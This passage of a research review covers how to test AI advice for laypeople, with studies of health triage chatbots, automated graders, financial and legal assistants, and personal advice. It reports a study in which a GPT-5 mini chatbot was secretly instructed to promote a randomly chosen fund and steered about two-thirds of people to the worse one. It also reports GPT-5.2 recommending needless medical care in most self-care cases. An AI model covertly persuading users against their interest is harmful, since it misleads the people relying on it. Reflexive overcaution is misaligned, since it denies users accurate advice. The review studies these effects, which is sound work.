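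This is the best reason to think that simulated users could eventually replace some trials. But the simulator was built from thousands of conversations with people, so it still depends on a human study. The questions also included all the information needed to answer them, so a simulator trained on discussions of physics problems hasn't learned which symptoms people forget to mention. A higher correlation also helps more with ranking questions by difficulty than with predicting the share of users who get them right.

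A developer could check a medical simulator against the Oxford team's published conversations. In a realistic simulator, the simulated users should send an incomplete first message about as often as the participants did, and leave out the same kinds of facts. They should also sometimes disagree about the same case and sometimes ignore good advice. A simulator that passes on ten cases might still fail on others, so the developer should keep some cases back for a second check.

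### Automated graders

Marking by hand would make these tests more expensive, and in most of the studies above another language model did at least some of the marking. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, has 5,000 synthetic conversations that 262 physicians helped design. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria that a good reply should meet, and a model checks the reply against them.

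One of HealthBench's themes is context-seeking, which means asking for missing facts before or while answering. If the last message lacks something important, a reply can earn points by asking for it. This improves on a test that forbids questions, as the Mount Sinai prompt did. The test ends with that reply, however, so it can show whether a model asks about the right fact, but not whether a user would answer or whether the model would then give better advice.

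The results also depend on the grader. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a reply leaves out something a patient needs to know. Three models were given several kinds of instructions and graded replies from 1,281 HealthBench conversations, plus 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health.

The usual measure of such a grader is the probability that it gives a worse mark to an incomplete reply than to a complete one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the graders scored between 0.49 and 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete replies, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all replies, which is no better than picking replies at random. Even when the grader and the clinicians both called a reply incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason only a quarter of the time. For one reply about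 pregnancy, the clinician said it lacked a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model listed a missing warning about pre-eclampsia.

The HealthBench half of this comparison is indirect, because DeLucia and colleagues had no clinicians' verdicts on whole replies and instead had GPT-4.1 check each one against the physicians' criteria. But the graders did no better on the other set, where clinicians had marked the omissions themselves.

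Graders are more reliable when the question is narrow. In the study of answer formats, the physician looked again at 15 disputed replies and each time agreed with at least one of the two AI graders about what the reply had literally told the patient to do. But the physician often disagreed with the vignettes' official answers about what the right advice was. In Luo and colleagues' study, two AI graders also agreed more on whether a diagnosis was correct (0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether false information had caused a wrong one (0.47).

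A developer can therefore let a model check whether a reply includes "call an ambulance", but should be wary of letting it judge whether the reply is complete. When DeLucia's graders wrongly marked a reply incomplete, it was most often because the reply left out something inessential. A chatbot trained to score well with these graders would probably write longer replies that are harder to act on.

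### Choosing a test

Exam questions, single-message tests and simulated users are most useful for deciding what to put into a trial. A developer with twenty drafts of a chatbot's instructions can drop the ones that produce a chatbot that never asks how a headache began, and test the best two with people. A failed test is worth repeating in a second format before the draft is rejected, because a model that picks the wrong letter on a multiple-choice question may give the right advice in words. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because each of these tests leaves out something that can go wrong with a real user.

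| Test | What it can rule out | What it cannot establish | When people are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | A model that lacks the medical knowledge | Whether users will decide correctly | Before claiming that the model helps anyone |
| Single message, one format | A product whose advice changes when an irrelevant detail does | How often users will get dangerous advice | When the advice depends on facts that the user must supply or check |
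| Single message, several formats | A result that comes only from the way of asking | What users will do with a conditional answer | When the formats disagree about which product is safer |
| Conversation with scripted answers | A model that doesn't ask for the deciding fact, or ignores it | Whether users will understand the question and answer it | When the model asks well and the remaining doubt is about users |
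| Simulated users | A model that fails even with a cooperative patient | The share of real users who will decide correctly | Until the simulator has matched people on similar cases, and again for a new kind of user or problem |
| Automated grader | Replies that lack a recommendation specified in advance | Whether a reply leaves out something that nobody listed | Clinicians to check a sample of the marks; users to show whether they act on the reply |

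## Newer models and advice outside health

The Oxford trial used models from 2024 and health cases, so its result may not hold for newer models or other kinds of advice. To check, a study would need to give members of the public a newer model and score each person's decision against a right answer.

No published health trial seems to have combined all three, though several large studies come close. *SymptomAI* (2026) compared five ways of instructing Gemini 2.0 Flash to discuss people's symptoms. The four that drew out more information produced more accurate diagnoses than the one that let users lead, but the study scored the model's diagnosis, not the user's decision. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered to 5,960 US adults, found that people more often felt ready for a doctor's visit after using a structured assistant than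 after using a plain chatbot. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 sessions on a symptom-assessment website, including what users said they would do next, but such logs can't show who was right. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered a medical exam question, read an analysis by a model such as GPT-5.1 and could then change their answer. These participants had medical training, so they weren't typical users.

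### A trial with GPT-5 mini

The closest match comes from finance. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked members of the public to choose between two index funds. Some participants first talked to a chatbot that ran on GPT-5 mini.

Participants first decided how much of a 100-unit income to invest in each of six rounds. They then saw two funds that tracked the same invented index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. The first fund is better for someone investing 45 units a round, leaving 39.1 units after fees and before any growth, compared with 37.8 in the second. The second is better for someone investing 100 (91.2 against 89.2). Each person had one right choice because the index affects both funds equally. The researchers paid participants according to what their investment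 earned.

The chatbot had information on how much the person was investing and what each fund charged. The researchers instructed it to promote one of the funds, chosen at random, and didn't tell participants about this. In some conversations they presented it as the bank's chatbot and said that the bank might profit from the choice. Other participants got advice from a person who earned a commission for selling a particular fund.

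| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Layperson on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini neutrally which fund was better, it was right in 99% of 1,000 tests. Participants whose chatbot promoted the better fund did 23.5 points better than unaided participants, which closed about two-thirds of the 35.3-point gap between unaided participants and the model. In the Oxford trial, people who used the models closed none of the gap in choosing the level of care.

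People did better than in the Oxford trial, but that could be because the chatbot already had every fact it needed, because there were only two options, or because it was trying to persuade them. The result therefore doesn't show that newer models have solved the problem. People still fell about 12 points short of the model alone. They didn't have to give the chatbot any facts, so the gap can't come from details they left out. It must come from how the chatbot argued for its answer or from people not following its advice.

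It is more worrying that about two-thirds of people chose the worse fund, which was certain to pay them less, even though anyone with a calculator could have checked the chatbot's claim. Knowing that a bank might profit made no clear difference.

If such a chatbot is right with probability m, these figures imply that its users choose the better fund with probability 0.872m + 0.344(1 − m). The chatbot helps only when this exceeds 0.637, which requires m to be above about 55%. GPT-5 mini is well above that threshold when its instructions are neutral. The true threshold may be lower for honest advice, because people might resist an accidental mistake more often than a deliberate sales pitch.

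### Newer models without a scored user

In health, the evidence on newer models covers their answers but not what people do with them. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 22 ChatGPT models the 45 patients' posts from the RepVig study, ten times each. The models chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. o1-mini, an older model, was the most accurate at 74%, and accuracy did not improve overall with newer releases.

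GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, got 217 of 450 answers wrong in its reasoning mode, an accuracy of 52%. All but one of the errors recommended too much care. It advised seeing a professional in nearly every self-care case and, on the published figures, going to an emergency department in about 29% of the appointment cases. Laypeople working alone had scored 62.4% on the same posts, so always following GPT-5.2 would have made them less accurate. The test can't show how often real users would ignore the excess caution or add details that changed the advice.

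GPT-5 had a different problem, inconsistency. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* found that it was right on some attempts and wrong on others in 19 of the 45 cases (42%). GPT-5.2 was more consistent, partly because it recommended professional care almost every time.

GPT-5 was also the only model that missed an emergency. Every model recognised one of the set's two emergencies every time, but GPT-5 missed the other in two of ten attempts without reasoning and three of ten with it. Kopka and colleagues found that taking the least urgent of ten answers raised accuracy by an average of 4 points across the models. With GPT-5, this rule would have missed that emergency, which illustrates why they warn users against it.

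Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have better evidence on what newer models tell real users. They compared the models used in 14,420 of the health conversations that ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated. Their AI judge rated a larger share of conversations high-risk with each successive main model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
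|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

The paper describes GPT-5.2 as falling back in India and Nigeria but not in Brazil or Pakistan, although its rate was below GPT-5.1's in all four countries. The GPT-5.2 figures come from 30 to 282 conversations per country. In a sample of 30, the rate would rise by ten percentage points if three more conversations were high-risk.

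Among 240 people who took health questions to both models, the share of high-risk conversations was 19.0% with GPT-5 and 27.8% with the newer GPT-5.1, so a change in who used ChatGPT doesn't fully explain the overall rise. But the same people may have asked riskier questions later, and the scoring may exaggerate the trend. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, so longer conversations had more chances to be counted as high-risk. If 5% of replies were high-risk, independently of one another, 14% of conversations with three replies would count as high-risk, and 26% of those with six. The researchers suggest that newer models may sustain longer conversations, in which case the rate could rise even if individual replies were no more dangerous.

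The two studies seem to disagree. Kopka's models sent too many people to a doctor, but in 44% of the high-risk conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read closely, the model left out a needed referral or played down the urgency. Much of this difference may come from the questions, since a model can be overcautious when asked about urgency and still fail to raise it unprompted. Kopka's models had to recommend a level of care, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT for an exercise plan hasn't asked whether to see a doctor. One user described chest pain on exertion and got a list of harmless causes.

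The donated conversations have an advantage for teams: real people described their own problems in their own words, so any harm from missing facts can show up in the replies. These rates don't show whether users followed the advice, because what they did next is unknown. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* can't show this either, because it had no users.

### Investment advice

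Greubel's chatbot had all the information that determined the right choice, but a financial adviser usually has to ask what the client wants. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and 64 people recruited at a university. Each participant played an investor from a short story that implied three preferences without listing them. The chatbot interviewed the participant, then discussed four companies one at a time. The participant then ranked the companies as investments, and the researchers compared the ranking with an expert's.

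The chatbots identified 70% of the preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert and 50% for guessing. They did as well as the expert for an investor who wanted growth and almost as well for one who wanted steady income. For a risk-taking investor looking for undervalued companies, they identified only 53%, compared with the expert's 89%. Some participants confused growth stocks with value stocks, or mixed up industries that follow the economy with those that don't. The model also invented preferences, especially when people sounded unsure or contradicted themselves.

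The researchers measured agreement with the expert's ranking on a scale from −1 (the reverse order) to 1 (the same order). Agreement averaged 0.11 when the chatbot didn't use the interview and 0.31 when it did. It was 0.48 where the interview had captured most of the preferences and −0.23 where the interview had failed.

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that a failed interview leads the chatbot to steer people towards unsuitable investments. They may be right, but the averages imply that only about 7 of the 29 interviews failed, so the conclusion is based on very few rankings. A participant who misunderstood the investor's story might also have given the chatbot wrong answers and ranked the companies badly regardless of the chatbot's advice.

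The evidence that people couldn't judge the advice is more direct. On a seven-point scale, they rated the chatbot that used their preferences and the one that didn't almost equally for understanding their needs (5.72 and 5.76). They noticed a difference only in how much financial knowledge the two chatbots provided. As with GPT-4o in the Oxford trial, people's willingness to use a chatbot was a poor guide to whether it had helped them. In a separate comparison, they were more willing to use an extroverted chatbot than a conscientious one (5.46 against 4.89), but their rankings agreed less with the expert's after talking to the extroverted one (0.12 against 0.26).

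### Personal problems

Some advice has no expert ranking to compare it with. In a UK AI Security Institute trial, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

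That figure is less impressive given that 59.5% of the control group, who chatted about hobbies, also said they had followed the advice they got. People reported their own behaviour, and some of them may already have planned to do what the chatbot suggested. Still, at least 60% reported following advice even when the stakes were high. Giving the chatbot background information about the person raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%.

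People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group right afterwards, but no different at the follow-up. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how either group compares with people who talked to nobody. The trial also used an extra program to replace potentially harmful replies.

Luettgau and colleagues measured reliance but not uptake, because nobody established which advice was correct. High reliance doesn't necessarily mean people accept advice blindly. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), people adopted moral advice from AI less often when it came with bad reasons.

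### Legal disputes

In law, as in medicine, one unmentioned fact can reverse the answer. A tenant who asks whether she can get her deposit back may not mention that she repainted the kitchen. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people leave out. Sixteen students saw the facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory. Law students included 86.6% of the key facts and other students 68.1%, although the law students' messages were only about a tenth longer.

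With so few students, the size of the difference is uncertain. The test also doesn't separate knowing which facts matter from remembering them, and a real tenant would remember her own kitchen. But the two groups wrote about the same amount and chose to include different things, which fits the idea that people omit facts because they don't know they are important.

Zhang and colleagues then tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 432 cases, each with a complete and an incomplete account. They instructed the models to ask when something was missing, and had another model play a client who answered willingly. Claude Opus 5 did best, but even with two attempts it asked a useful question in only 74% of the incomplete cases. After asking questions, the models were on average still 24% worse at predicting the court's decision than when they had the complete account.

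Real users may give the model even less information. In *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025), 1,252 people sent 3,847 questions to GPT-4 through a Czech legal-advice organisation, and 70% of the questions contained no facts of a case. Many didn't need any, because 65% asked for general information. No trial seems to have scored what laypeople decided to do about a legal problem after consulting a model.

### What should make the gap larger or smaller

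These studies differ in too many ways to rank fields by the size of the gap between the model alone and people using it. The features of a task are a better basis for predicting the gap than its field, because tasks within a field can differ. For example, asking which of two funds costs less is more like asking about a drug dose than like asking how to invest for retirement.

| Feature of the task | Expected gap | Has anyone tested it? |
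|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on facts the user doesn't know to mention | Larger | With simulated legal clients, but not with people's final decisions |
| Many options look plausible | Larger | Not directly |
| Feedback comes late or never | Larger | Only by comparing different experiments |
| The user knows the subject | Usually smaller | For describing legal cases, with 16 students |
| The answer depends on the user's preferences | Smaller if the user can state them, larger if not | Partly, in the investment study |

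With one change, Greubel's experiment could test what happens when the chatbot lacks a fact it needs. The better fund depends on how much the person invests, so the researchers could withhold that amount from the chatbot. It would then have to ask, and the user would have to answer correctly. Comparing these users with those whose chatbot was given the amount would show how much worse people choose when the chatbot has to ask for it. Adding more funds would test whether having more plausible options makes good advice harder to follow.

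In the Oxford trial, the gap was much larger for naming conditions than for choosing among five levels of care. This fits the prediction about options, but the two tasks were also scored differently.

When feedback comes late, a bad choice can go unnoticed for decades. An investor in the more expensive fund may see 30 years of growth and feel satisfied, because no statement shows what the other fund would have returned. The best evidence that feedback matters is still the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, which lacked random assignment.

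Expertise helps people describe the problem and recognise bad advice, but experts may also reject good advice, as the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues often did.

Preferences are the feature most likely to let a person and a model together beat the model alone, because the user can supply something the model can't look up. This works only if people know what they want and can express it, which the risk-taking investors often couldn't do. Decisions that depend on preferences are also harder to score. No outside expert can say whether a woman should leave her job, but researchers could ask her beforehand to rank what matters to her, such as pay, free time and living near her parents, and then check how well her decision fits that ranking.
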